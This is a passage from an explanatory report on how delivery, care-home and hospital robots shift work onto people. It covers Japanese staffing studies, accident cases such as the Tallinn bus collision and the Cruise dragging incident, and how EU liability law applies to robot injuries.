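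Customers have taken over the last part of the trip, including the stairs or lift. Woowa's robots stop on the ground floor, and nearly 60 percent of customers collect their order within a minute. Kim admits that having to come down puts some people off, and that even free delivery hasn't attracted users as quickly as the company wanted. In Woowa's internal survey of about 1,400 users, 93 percent were satisfied, but this leaves out people who never tried the service because they would have to come down.

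Robots may eventually spare customers the trip downstairs to collect their orders. Woowa plans to deliver to apartment doors in 2027, according to Lim, and its competitor Yogiyo is already testing this in one Seoul apartment complex. The robots have to get through entrance doors and use lifts, and Kim says the cost to residents is one of the obstacles. If residents end up paying for the equipment, they will no longer have to go downstairs for deliveries, but they will all share the cost, including those who never order anything.

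Shops in the two test districts took over loading and some troubleshooting, while pedestrians and street workers took over much of the work of avoiding collisions and clearing the way. The robot companies don't pay for this work, so it looks like a saving in their accounts. Whether robot delivery takes less work overall is still unknown, because nobody has added up the time these people spend and compared it with a delivery rider's.

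### What operators would have to publish

Cheon and Shin suggest requiring companies to report their intervention rates and the working conditions of their staff. They would also have trial programmes assess how much work the robots create for participating shops. To test the efficiency claim, a company would need to publish at least the following for the same period and area:

- **Deliveries and interventions.** The number of completed and failed deliveries, and the number of interventions of each kind. Confirming a crossing, steering remotely and sending someone to fetch the robot should count separately.
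- **Time.** How long robots waited for an operator and how long the operator then needed, including the longest cases as well as the averages.
- **Place.** Where each intervention happened, with separate rates for road crossings, narrow sidewalks, shop doors and customers' entrances.
- **Missed problems.** Collisions, blocked paths and wrong turns in which the robot didn't ask for help. Without these, a company that ignores its robots would appear to have the best ones.
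- **Working hours.** All paid hours per delivery, including those of remote operators, field staff, testers, loaders and mechanics.

Even complete company records would leave out the café worker and the cargo driver. Independent observers could walk with a random sample of robots, at night and in the rain as well as at lunchtime, and time everyone who helps or gives way. They could then compare their notes with the company's log of the same trips. Observers would also need to follow riders who deliver similar orders from the same shops, since riders also take up sidewalk space and shop staff's time.

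## Field studies and staffing data from care homes and hospitals

Care homes and hospitals have to use their own staff for most of the work their robots require, whereas delivery companies can leave some of it to strangers. Staffing figures in care homes and hospitals should therefore give some indication of whether robots save or create work. Economists who surveyed hundreds of Japanese nursing homes found more staff in homes with robots. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in one Japanese home and saw the carers turn against its robots.

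### Robots that monitor, lift and move

*Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) studied 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26 percent had at least one robot, and some had several types.

| Type of robot | Share of homes | What it does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 14.9% | Detects that a resident has left the bed, fallen or needs help | Go to the resident and help |
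| Lifting | 7.7% | Helps a carer move a resident, for example from bed to wheelchair | Position the resident and direct the lift |
| Mobility | 5.3% | Helps a resident move around, bathe or use the toilet | Supervise and assist |
| Communication | 2.8% | Offers comfort and interaction | Set it up and introduce it |

Japanese policy defines care robots broadly, and most are far from autonomous. A monitoring robot determines when to call a carer but can't help someone who has fallen get up. A lifting robot works only when a carer uses it, and more than half of the homes with lifting robots had a type that the carer wears.

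### Staff numbers, contracts and turnover

Homes with robots employed 48 carers on average, compared with 40 in homes without them. But the homes with robots were also larger, and more of them had a personnel manager and tried to keep staff by improving wages. Adjusting for such differences shrinks the gap to about 4 percent, which could be due to chance. The adjusted figure may still understate any positive effect of robots on staffing, because homes that struggle to hire may be especially keen to buy them.

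Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in public subsidies. From 2015, some of Japan's prefectures paid part of the price of a care robot, typically half, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). By 2017, some planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home, and others none. A home's location therefore affected its chance of having a robot, but the subsidy plan should not have affected its staffing in any other way. Economists call such a factor an instrumental variable. Roughly, the calculation is:

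effect of having robots = difference in staffing linked to subsidies / difference in robot ownership linked to subsidies

By this method, robots increased the number of carers by about 28 percent, nurses by 39 percent and all staff by 26 percent. The whole increase came from non-regular employees, who often work part-time, on more flexible contracts with fewer benefits. The number of regular employees did not clearly change. Robots also made managers 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem, with a plausible range of 2 to 50 points. Neither revenue growth nor carer turnover clearly changed.

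The direction of the staffing result is easier to believe than its size. In an average home, a 28 percent increase is about 12 more carers, which is a lot to attribute to robots that mostly monitor beds. The average subsidy plan raised a home's chance of having a robot by only about nine percentage points, and the estimate divides the difference in staffing by that small number, which magnifies errors. If homes in a prefecture with an average plan had 1 percent more carers for some unrelated reason, robots would appear to add 11 percent. Eggleston and colleagues found similar labour markets in prefectures with and without subsidies, which makes such an error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

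The survey also counts staff rather than the hours they work, so a home that replaces one full-time carer with two part-timers appears to have added staff even if its residents get no more care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge this. Their data are good evidence against large job losses in the early years of care robots, but weak evidence that residents got more staff time.

An earlier version of the research, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found that robots lowered the monthly wages of regular nurses. The researchers considered this consistent with a lighter workload, but a nurse might not see lighter work for less pay as an improvement. The 2026 version does not report this estimate.

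Three of the same researchers surveyed homes themselves in 2020 and 2022. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) found the strongest link with staffing for monitoring robots. Homes had an average of 7.7 of these in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. Fewer employees left as homes added robots. The estimate of 1.2 extra staff seems more realistic than 12 extra carers, although it concerns adding robots rather than having any at all.

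Homes with more robots also used restraints less and had fewer bed sores, especially if the robots were for monitoring. This may be because staff who know at once when a resident gets up have less reason to restrain her. Mobility robots, however, were associated with more falls. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by an American think tank, reports a 26 percent drop in bed sores and a 7 percent drop in night-time falls. These are correlations, so some of the improvement may come from managers who were already improving care in other ways when they bought robots.

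### The home that sent its robots back

Sakura, the care home Wright studied in his 2023 book *Robots Won't Save Japan*, tried three robots for six weeks, according to Allison's review of the book. Hug lifted residents, the robotic seal Paro gave comfort, and the humanoid Pepper helped with recreation.

Carers rejected the lifting robot Hug perhaps more than any other robot, even though over 80 percent of them reported back pain, Wright says in an interview with Danely in *Relatives and Robots*. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Lifting a resident also involves human contact, and Hug could help only with the physical task.

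The robots also brought new work. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes a passage from the book in which Wright lists moving the robots, cleaning them, starting them up, repeatedly explaining them to residents, watching them during use and putting them away. Carers thus had task responsibility for the machines as well as the residents. Wright says this manual work tended to displace the skilled work of talking to residents and building relationships with them.

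Sakura's director concluded that none of the three robots had saved enough labour, and the robots were returned (Hundt, 2024, *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*). The staff did not object to technology in general. They already kept records on tablets, and the home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners because carers didn't want to clean the floors.

### How both findings can be true

The two kinds of research mostly concern different machines. Sakura tried a lifting robot, a robotic seal (Paro) and a humanoid (Pepper), while the economists' strongest results are for monitoring robots. A bedside sensor stays in place, so nobody has to wheel it out and explain it before every use. Only 2.8 percent of the homes in the 2017 survey had a communication robot, so robots like Paro and Pepper could have been useless without affecting the average much.

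Homes also choose whether to keep their robots. Once Sakura had returned its robots, a survey would count it as a home without robots and leave its extra work out of the results for homes with them. The surveys therefore mostly describe homes where robots worked well enough to keep, or where nobody had yet removed them. According to Allison, Wright suspects that fewer facilities use care robots than say they have introduced them.

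Eggleston and colleagues think that homes with robots have more staff because robots make carers' work easier, which helps homes attract and keep them. But a home would also need more staff if its robots created extra work, such as moving them, watching them and explaining them to people. The better retention suggests that the work became easier, at least on average. However, the survey answers came from homes' managers, while Wright observed the carers directly.

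Managers and carers may well see the same robot differently. In the economists' 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, 72 percent agreed that monitoring robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a separate government survey, 42 percent of workers who had used such robots said that they reduced the psychological burden. The questions differed, so the gap isn't exact, but it is a reason to ask night-shift staff about the robots.

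Wright's fieldwork has the opposite weakness, since it covers one home for only six weeks. Staff may have spent much of that time learning to use the robots. The fieldwork can show how robots create work, but one home is too few to estimate how often this happens.

### A fall alarm at three in the morning

Suppose one carer looks after 20 residents at night and, without monitoring, visits each room every two hours. A resident who falls lies on the floor for an hour on average, and for two hours at worst. If a sensor detects the fall and alerts the carer, the carer might arrive in five minutes.

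The home may then decide that it needs fewer rounds. In the government survey, 32 percent of workers who had used monitoring robots said that they visited residents' rooms less often. If this home cuts its rounds to one every six hours and the sensor misses one fall in 20, the average wait is still only about 14 minutes. But a resident whose fall the sensor misses may lie on the floor for up to six hours instead of two. The figures for this home are invented, but any home that replaces visits with alarms faces this trade-off.

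A carer on a round may find a resident who is cold, in pain, or awake and frightened, which a bed sensor may not detect. But the sensor may show that a resident gets up five times a night, which a carer who looks in every two hours could easily miss. Residents may also sleep better if nobody opens the door to check on them.

Fall-detection software now determines which movements trigger an alarm, at a sensitivity that the maker or a manager has chosen. When an alarm sounds, the carer still decides whether to leave a resident she is helping in the bathroom. If most alarms turn out to be residents rolling over, she will sensibly start to finish other work first, and may do so when someone has actually fallen.

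The carer's task responsibility changes from completing each round to answering each alarm. The system may record an alarm at 3:02 and her arrival at 3:19, but not that she spent those 17 minutes keeping somebody else from falling. The manager who put one carer in charge of 20 residents may bear more moral responsibility for the delay than she does. Blaming her would be even less fair if the sensor failed to raise an alarm and the home had told her to rely on it.

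### Transport robots in hospitals

Hospital transport robots move by themselves, so they take over more of the physical task than most care robots, but they still need people at both ends of the trip. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) describes older fieldwork on how staff respond to these robots. In 2008, Mutlu and Forlizzi found that one hospital unit welcomed a delivery robot while another resented the same robot, depending on the workload and the interruptions it caused. In 2012, Ljungblad and colleagues found that staff treated a robot at different times as an alien object, a machine, a worker and a colleague.

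In the best recent field study, Warmbein and Sehn (2025) and their team followed nurses on a nuclear medicine ward in Munich for seven months. Patients requested water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes through an app, and a robot called JEEVES brought the items in refrigerated drawers. The ward suited a robot. Patients were stable and had to stay in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment, few visitors came, and the robot kept to one corridor because fire doors blocked the way to the next.

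The technology had no direct effect on how far the nurses walked or how stressed they felt. Nurses took fewer long walks late in the trial than in the month with only the app, but the difference from the period before the trial was not statistically significant. Two-thirds of all walks were shorter than ten metres, and a robot that fetches towels can't replace many of those. The researchers observed only one nurse per shift, so they could have missed a small reduction in walking.

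Nurses also had extra work explaining the technology to patients and setting up the app. Patients stayed for only three to five days, so this work would continue with new patients even after the staff had learned to use the system.

The maker's employees were on site to step in, usually from 8 or 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., six days a week. Over six months, this comes to roughly 1,400 hours, even if only one employee was present at a time. Patients made about 490 service requests in that period, so an operator was present for nearly three hours per request. A regular service would need much less supervision than a research trial. But the maker had trained the ward's staff to deal with error messages and emergencies, so they would probably take over some of this work once the operators left.

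A larger trial looks much better for the robots. In a 2026 study, Li, Liu and Gao compared ten robots with 19 human porters at a Chinese hospital over six months. The robots delivered drugs and specimens 32 to 36 percent faster, left out fewer items and made 7.3 times as many trips. Each robot made about 14 times as many trips as a porter, far more than the difference in speed can explain. The robots may have worked longer hours, or porters may have combined several deliveries in one trip. The number of trips is therefore a poor measure of the work saved, although faster deliveries still help wards waiting for drugs.

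The timing of a robot's request for help also matters. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated two robots, using 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg and their own assumptions about staffing and handling times. A dispatch rule designed to minimise delays sent out 46 percent of its robot trips when no porter was free. For the delivery alone, this is reasonable because a robot is most useful when everyone is busy, but somebody still has to load it, so the robot either interrupts a busy person or waits.

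One simple rule was to send a robot only if idle staff could help it. This halved the calls to staff and reduced delays, mostly because it used the robots less. Average delays were still shortest when human porters worked alone. In another simulation based on the same requests, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) found that two robots needed 56 minutes of staff support per 100 beds a day. Porters also had 11.5 minutes less free time in stretches of ten minutes or more, and shorter stretches are little use to a hospital that hopes to give staff other work.

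There is little field evidence on who rescues a stuck robot. The first simulation assumes that a fault occurs on 2 percent of trips and takes an average of 12 extra minutes to resolve, which averages about 14 seconds per trip. Coordinating loading takes about two minutes on every trip, and cleaning after a specimen delivery takes another two. If these assumptions are roughly right, routine help takes far more staff time than rescues, although a rescue may come at a much worse moment.

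In one pilot at the Mayo Clinic, a robot carried specimens between two laboratory areas and completed every task without a human escort. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics*, a review that describes the pilot, warns that evidence on such robots is sparse and often comes from pilots or vendors. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, patients on a ward waited a long time because the robot moved slowly and sometimes needed several attempts at a task. Nurses accepted this for ordinary items but were more cautious about medication, and they still had to assign the robot its tasks.

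Makers' figures need checking too. Diligent Robotics says its hospital robot Moxi has saved staff nearly 600,000 hours over more than a million tasks, which works out to up to 36 minutes per task. But Moxi's average task takes only 20 to 26 minutes, according to The Robot Report. For the claim to hold, a person would have to take about ten minutes longer than the robot, and staff would have to spend no time loading or unloading it. This could happen if one robot trip replaced several errands, but it seems unlikely for an ordinary delivery.

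### Less human contact, or more time for it?

Robert and Linda Sparrow doubted that laboratory tests show much about commercial care robots. In 2006 they also argued that robots would reduce older people's contact with other humans, because almost every care task also meets social or emotional needs that a robot can't meet. They thought that even if robots took over only chores, economic pressure would probably lead managers to cut staff instead of giving staff more time with residents.

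The usual reply is that a carer who lifts and checks less can talk more. Lee and colleagues found that as robots took over a larger share of particular tasks, carers shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. The staffing data also count against the prediction of job cuts. Japanese rules require at least one carer or nurse for every three residents, but the long-stay homes in the 2017 survey averaged one for every 1.2 residents by headcount. These homes could apparently have cut staff legally, but those with robots did not clearly do so.

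However, these homes are all non-profit, charge prices fixed by the government, and have great difficulty finding staff. Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction could still come true in a for-profit home that can easily hire fewer people. In Japan, ITIF reports 3 percent fewer full-time carers in homes with robots. Residents may know a changing group of part-timers less well, although better retention would help.

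Their point about the social side of chores has better support. Sakura's carers spoke of needing to be close to residents, and Wright found that the robots increased the distance between them. A carer who lifts a resident by hand has to hold her, and a machine can remove that contact even if nobody loses a job. A monitoring robot also reduces contact when it makes visits unnecessary, although some residents may prefer not to be woken at night.

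None of these findings measures how many minutes a day somebody spends with a resident. Staff and residents may also disagree about which contact matters. At Sakura, the objection that robots interfered with the personal touch came mainly from staff, while some residents welcomed the robots, particularly Paro.

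## Accident reports

Companies rarely publish what happened when one of their robots hurt somebody, so outsiders mostly depend on news articles, police reports and lawsuits. The recent collision in Tallinn is a good example because the bus had a camera and both companies gave their accounts.

### The Tallinn collision

At about 6 p.m. on Monday, 26 October 2026, a delivery robot drove onto a crossing at the junction of Luise and Tehnika streets while the light was red. *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (Kaper, 2026) reports that the robot belonged to Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, but that Starship had developed it and was operating it. A city bus driver braked hard, and standing passengers fell, but the bus still hit the robot and pushed it across the road.

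The municipal transport company, Tallinn Transport, reported that up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). Later articles dropped the "up to" and reported nine, and *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) even reported "at least nine".

Tallinn Transport also said that the robot had left before the police arrived, which could be an offence. Andrei Novikov, a member of its board, said, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way."

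Starship denies this. According to The Machine Record, the company's telemetry (the data a robot sends back to it) showed the robot at a safe spot beside the road for several minutes. Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo, gave a slightly different account in IT之家's *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), a Chinese retelling of an article in El Cronista. He said the robot stayed at the scene for about ten minutes, then contacted a support team and came off the road.

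Both companies could be right, because the robot may have waited and still been gone when the police came. But it matters whether a remote operator or the software moved it. If an operator parked it out of traffic, the police can ask the operator why. If the software resumed the delivery after a collision, as Wilkins suggests, other robots with the same software might do the same.

Starship blamed the misread signal on the darkness, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position. IT之家 adds that a light sensor had not worked properly. A broken sensor would affect one robot, while a recognition error could affect every robot that uses a similar junction at night. A recognition error fits Starship's response better, because the company rerouted its robots away from the junction, as The Machine Record reports, and announced software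 changes, according to AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies*.

Aaviksoo said that there were many lessons to learn but that "exceptional situations do occur". Darkness at six in the evening is normal in Tallinn for months every winter, and lit advertisements are normal too, though the combination of lights may have been unusual.

Starship's explanation accounts for the misread traffic light but not for the robot's failure to avoid the bus. Its robots are also supposed to notice an approaching vehicle and back up to the kerb, so misreading the light should not have caused a collision by itself. Perhaps the robot detected the bus too late. Or perhaps the software had classified the robot's light as green and therefore predicted that the bus would stop, in which case the same mistake disabled both safeguards.

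Starship contacted the police and opened an internal inquiry, according to a report by the news agency dpa that the Macedonian broadcaster Sitel carried. Novikov said it was up to the police to establish what had happened. The published explanation of the cause is still Starship's own, since The Machine Record links to no document from a regulator or court and its latest source dates from 8 November.

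### Where a person could have stepped in

The best opportunity to prevent the accident came long before it, when Starship chose the crossing. Someone could have checked the crossing after dark, required a remote operator to confirm each trip across it, or connected the robots to the traffic lights, as Starship does in some areas. An operator would have seen the same bright advertisement through the robot's camera, but might still have recognised the red light.

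After leaving the kerb, the robot would have crossed a 3.5-metre traffic lane in about two seconds at its usual speed of 6.4 kilometres an hour. Because the software had misread the light, nothing would have triggered an alert. To intervene, an operator would have had to be watching this robot by chance, recognise the mistake and stop it within a few seconds. Even then, stopping it in the wrong lane would not have helped.

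The bus driver, who had nothing to do with the delivery, was the one who stepped in, by braking. Tallinn Transport said that the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching. The driver had to choose between braking while passengers were standing and hitting a low object that, seen for half a second, could have been a pushchair. The braking threw the passengers to the floor, but it would be unfair to blame the driver for it.

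After the impact, someone at Starship could have kept the robot in place until the police arrived, or moved it only to the roadside. The better choice depends on whether the robot was blocking traffic and whether anyone was lying near it. A support team can judge this only if the camera still works and the software waits for their decision.

### Arizona and Los Angeles

According to Wilkins, a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship. She alleges that a robot pushed her to the ground and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up.

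A police report describes a similar accident at Arizona State University in September 2023, though it is unclear whether this is the accident in the lawsuit. According to 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Knocked Over Pedestrian, Company Offered ‘Promo Codes’ to Apologize*, a Starship robot ran into a university employee after "abruptly changing direction", and she fell and was hurt. The AI Incident Database adds that the robot had reversed into her and reportedly moved towards her again while she was on the ground. A Starship employee asked the police for her contact details to offer her insurance information and "promo codes".

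If the report is accurate, the accident may have happened because Starship's robots reverse to let people pass on narrow sidewalks. A robot that backs away from one pedestrian can back into another. The reported second movement is more worrying, because a robot that stops after any contact and waits for a person would not have made it.

A widely shared video from September 2025 showed a Serve robot and a man on a mobility scooter colliding on a Los Angeles sidewalk. The man said the robot cut in front of him and stopped. Serve said no remote operator was driving the robot.

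If Serve is right, no operator steered the robot into his path. But an operator might have been watching, and the company still chose how the robot behaves when it meets a wheelchair or scooter. Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a robot at walking pace, and it works well if the other person can step around it, but someone on a scooter may have nowhere to go except off the kerb.

Stopping can also endanger the robot itself. The AI Incident Database lists a 2022 incident in Oregon in which a freight train ran over a Starship robot stranded on a railway crossing.

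### The Cruise investigation

The investigation into a crash involving a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was more thorough than any into a delivery-robot accident. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody inside. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped.

The car then moved off again with the woman underneath, dragging her about six metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over out of the traffic. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

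Pulling over is a sensible rule after most minor crashes, because a stationary car can cause another crash. The rule failed here because the software had lost track of the woman. Staff had decided months or years earlier that the car could pull over without human approval, and nobody ordered it to do so that night.

Cruise also hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. The firm found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the next day. In those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said it had learned about the dragging from another agency.

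Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise was paying the firm, so this conclusion deserves some caution. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report that omitted the dragging.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then stopped driverless trips everywhere and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 in the criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

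Cruise had a strong reason to pay for such a detailed inquiry because a regulator could take away its permits, but a company whose sidewalk robot knocks someone down may have no such reason.

### Who holds the decisive record

In all these cases, the company had the best evidence. A robot's cameras have the closest view of the accident, and its logs can show how the software classified the scene, whether it requested help and what the remote operator did. The company also employs the people who can interpret the logs. A victim usually has only a memory of a few frightening seconds and perhaps a bystander's phone video that starts too late.

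Even a good video can't establish who controlled the robot. Video of the scooter collision in Los Angeles was public, but only Serve's records can confirm that no operator was driving. Tallinn Transport's bus camera footage is better than most outside evidence because it shows the impact, but it can't show what the robot's software had detected.

Companies can also withhold their recordings. After a Starship robot hit the bumper of a car waiting at a traffic light in Frisco, Texas, in 2020, the company reportedly refused to release the video, according to AI Incident Database's *Starship Delivery Robot Scuffed Bumper of a Resident’s Car in Texas*. A company may have good reasons not to publish a video, such as protecting passers-by who appear in it, but these don't justify keeping it from an investigator.

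Another crash in Tallinn shows how much easier an inquiry can be when a person is driving. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* describes a taxi that was carrying a passenger while an operator steered it from about 15 kilometres away. Police said that the operator stopped at a red light and then went through the junction, where the taxi collided with a car whose driver could not see it. Nobody was hurt. The police could question the operator about that decision, whereas with an autonomous robot they need the log.

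### Event recorders and independent investigators

Aircraft carry flight recorders, and in many countries independent bodies investigate accidents to prevent the next one, separately from any court case about blame. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposed a similar recorder for robots. It would continuously store what a robot's sensors detect, what the robot does and, as far as possible, the decisions its software makes. Winfield and colleagues later drafted an open standard for the recorder, so that investigators would not need a different tool for each manufacturer's robots.

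In Tallinn, such a recorder would need to store the camera images of the traffic light, the software's classification of the light and its confidence score, the time the software first detected the bus, and every command sent to the robot before and after the impact. It should also record the time of each transfer of control and what the remote operator could see. With this data, an investigator could find out in an afternoon whether a person or the software had moved the robot.

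The recorder's data would be less useful for explaining why the software misread the light. A neural network's output shows that it classified a red light as green, but not which part of the image caused the mistake. To find out, investigators would have to rerun the same software with the advertisement removed from the image, or with the light at a different angle. They would need the company's cooperation or the legal power to demand it.

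In *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), Winfield and colleagues therefore propose a process to go with the recorder. Investigators would collect the data, interview witnesses and examine both the robot and the organisations around it. The paper works through an invented accident in which an older person who lives with a care robot is found injured at home. The records might show that the robot failed to call for help, but investigators would still have to ask who set it up and whether anyone was responding to its alerts.

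Privacy is the main objection to a recorder in a care home, because one good enough to reconstruct a fall may also capture the person getting undressed. The recorder could overwrite its data after a few hours unless an accident happens, and store distances and movements instead of video where these are enough. The home might still want to use the data to monitor its staff, so it shouldn't be able to open the recorder on its own.

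Sending a team of investigators to every minor accident would also cost too much. Investigators could fully examine accidents with serious injuries and look for patterns in the rest, such as several robots reversing into people. To make those patterns visible, companies would have to report minor accidents too.

### Why the cases give no accident rate

A single well-documented accident can prove that a type of failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The Cruise accident shows that a manoeuvre designed for safety can injure someone after the software misjudges a collision. If Starship's explanation is correct, the Tallinn case shows that a robot can enter a road by mistake without alerting anyone.

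The AI Incident Database lists five incidents under Starship's name, and people reportedly got hurt in two of them. The company has made 10 million deliveries, so the rate would be one accident with injuries per five million deliveries. But the database contains only reported accidents, and minor injuries without a video or a police report are easy to miss.

Even if the list included every accident with injuries, two cases are so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one accident per 40 million deliveries to one per 1.4 million. The result also depends on whether one counts accidents or injured people, since including the bus passengers raises the number of injured from one to as many as ten.

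The number of deliveries is also a poor measure of exposure, because a robot that stays on a university campus may cross few busy roads. The risk of running a red light should therefore be calculated per crossing. To compare the safety of robots and couriers, researchers would need the same figures for couriers on bicycles and motorcycles, who also run red lights but seldom make international news for it.

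## Liability law, oversight duties and safety standards

If a delivery robot crosses on red and a bus passenger breaks her wrist as a result, liability law determines who pays for her treatment and lost wages. Safety rules and oversight duties apply earlier and are supposed to prevent such accidents.

### What an injured person must prove

Under fault liability, people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. Under strict liability, whoever runs a particular risk pays for the resulting harm, even if they were careful. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, also without proof of carelessness.

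| Kind of liability | What the passenger must prove | What can defeat her claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Her injury, the defendant's carelessness, and that one caused the other | The defendant took reasonable care |
| Strict | Her injury, and that the risk covered by the rule caused it | A narrow exception, such as a natural disaster |
| Product | Her injury, a defect, and that one caused the other | The product was safe enough, or nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

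She can sue several companies on several grounds, although she can collect the full amount only once.

### Who pays the bus passenger

In the Tallinn collision, a robot built and operated by Starship entered a crossing on a red light, and the bus driver braked hard. An injured passenger could consider claims against Starship, as both the robot's operator and its maker, and against the bus company.

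In a fault claim against the operating company, she would argue that it should have checked the crossing after dark or connected its robots to the traffic lights. Starship could reply that the combination of lights was exceptional. It would be harder to argue that a collision with a bus was unforeseeable, because a robot had already hit the wheel of a turning bus in Tallinn in April 2020, according to Daily Baltic. Nobody was injured. Estonian law also generally presumes fault once she has shown that the defendant unlawfully caused the harm. In many other countries, she would have to prove the carelessness herself, even though most of the evidence would be on the company's servers.

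Under strict liability she would not have to make that argument, but only if a strict liability rule covers the robot. Estonia's Law of Obligations Act has such a rule for especially dangerous things and activities. A court might well decide that a small robot moving at walking pace is not especially dangerous, even though it can force a bus full of standing passengers to brake.

The bus is clearly covered by the same act. Whoever is in possession of a motor vehicle generally pays for injuries caused by its operation, whether or not the driver made a mistake. The passenger's easiest claim may therefore be against the bus company or its insurer, although the driver probably did nothing wrong. The company or insurer could then try to recover the money from Starship, but would have to prove what the robot did.

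A product claim would be against Starship as the maker. She would have to show that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A robot that can't reliably recognise a red light at night seems to fail that test. The robot was already in use in October 2026, so the EU's 1985 product liability rules apply. Under those rules, she must prove the defect and has no EU-wide right to see the maker's evidence.

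### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes proof easier for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026. Member states must write the rules into their own law.

The directive counts software as a product. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which reproduces the reasoning behind the original proposal, explains that liability without fault should cover all movable things, including software built into something else. A company that supplies faulty navigation software can therefore be liable alongside the company that builds the robot. If a robot from 2025 gets new software in 2027, a victim could perhaps argue that the new version is a separate product and falls under the new rules, but courts will have to settle this.

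Anyone who makes a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer, so a company that builds robots for itself can't avoid liability on the ground that it never sold them. The term also covers a company that presents itself as the maker by putting its name on a product. Bolt's name was associated with the Tallinn robot, so in a future case a victim could try to sue the brand as well as the builder.

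Suppose the same accident happens in 2027 with a new robot. The passenger sues the maker and presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the bus company's video. The court must then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form. She could then obtain the robot's logs and the software's classification of the traffic light.

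She still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence
- she shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

Driving onto a road against a red light is arguably an obvious malfunction. If the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that she has shown to be likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

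The maker can no longer avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the robot entered service if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update under its control. It can still argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That would be difficult to argue if the defect involved darkness or illuminated advertisements, because any company can test for those conditions. A later improvement to the software doesn't by itself prove that the old version was defective, so makers have no legal reason to delay a fix.

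European Union law also prevents a maker from reducing what it owes a victim because someone else was partly at fault. If the bus driver braked too hard, the maker still owes the passenger the full amount, though it may try to recover some of it from the bus company under national law. A contract can't limit the maker's liability to her either. Her own fault can reduce her compensation, for example if a court decides she should have been holding on.

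These rules fit the medication robot from the philosophical debate well. A court has to consider the needs of the intended users and the effects of any continued learning by the robot, so a drawer that unlocks for a confused patient is hard to defend. The daughter who didn't answer the alert is a third party, so the maker could not cite her silence to reduce the compensation it owes her mother.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. It therefore covers the passenger's broken phone but not the dented bus. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect and which company was liable.

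### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A hospital that buys a transport robot isn't normally its manufacturer, so a visitor who thinks the hospital used the robot carelessly has to bring a fault claim. The new directive doesn't help the visitor get evidence from the hospital for such a claim.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill part of this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The claimant would still have had to establish the fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Fault claims against hospitals, care homes and shops that use robots therefore still depend on national law, even though they often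 decide where a robot goes and how many staff look after it.

### Supervision in the Machinery Regulation

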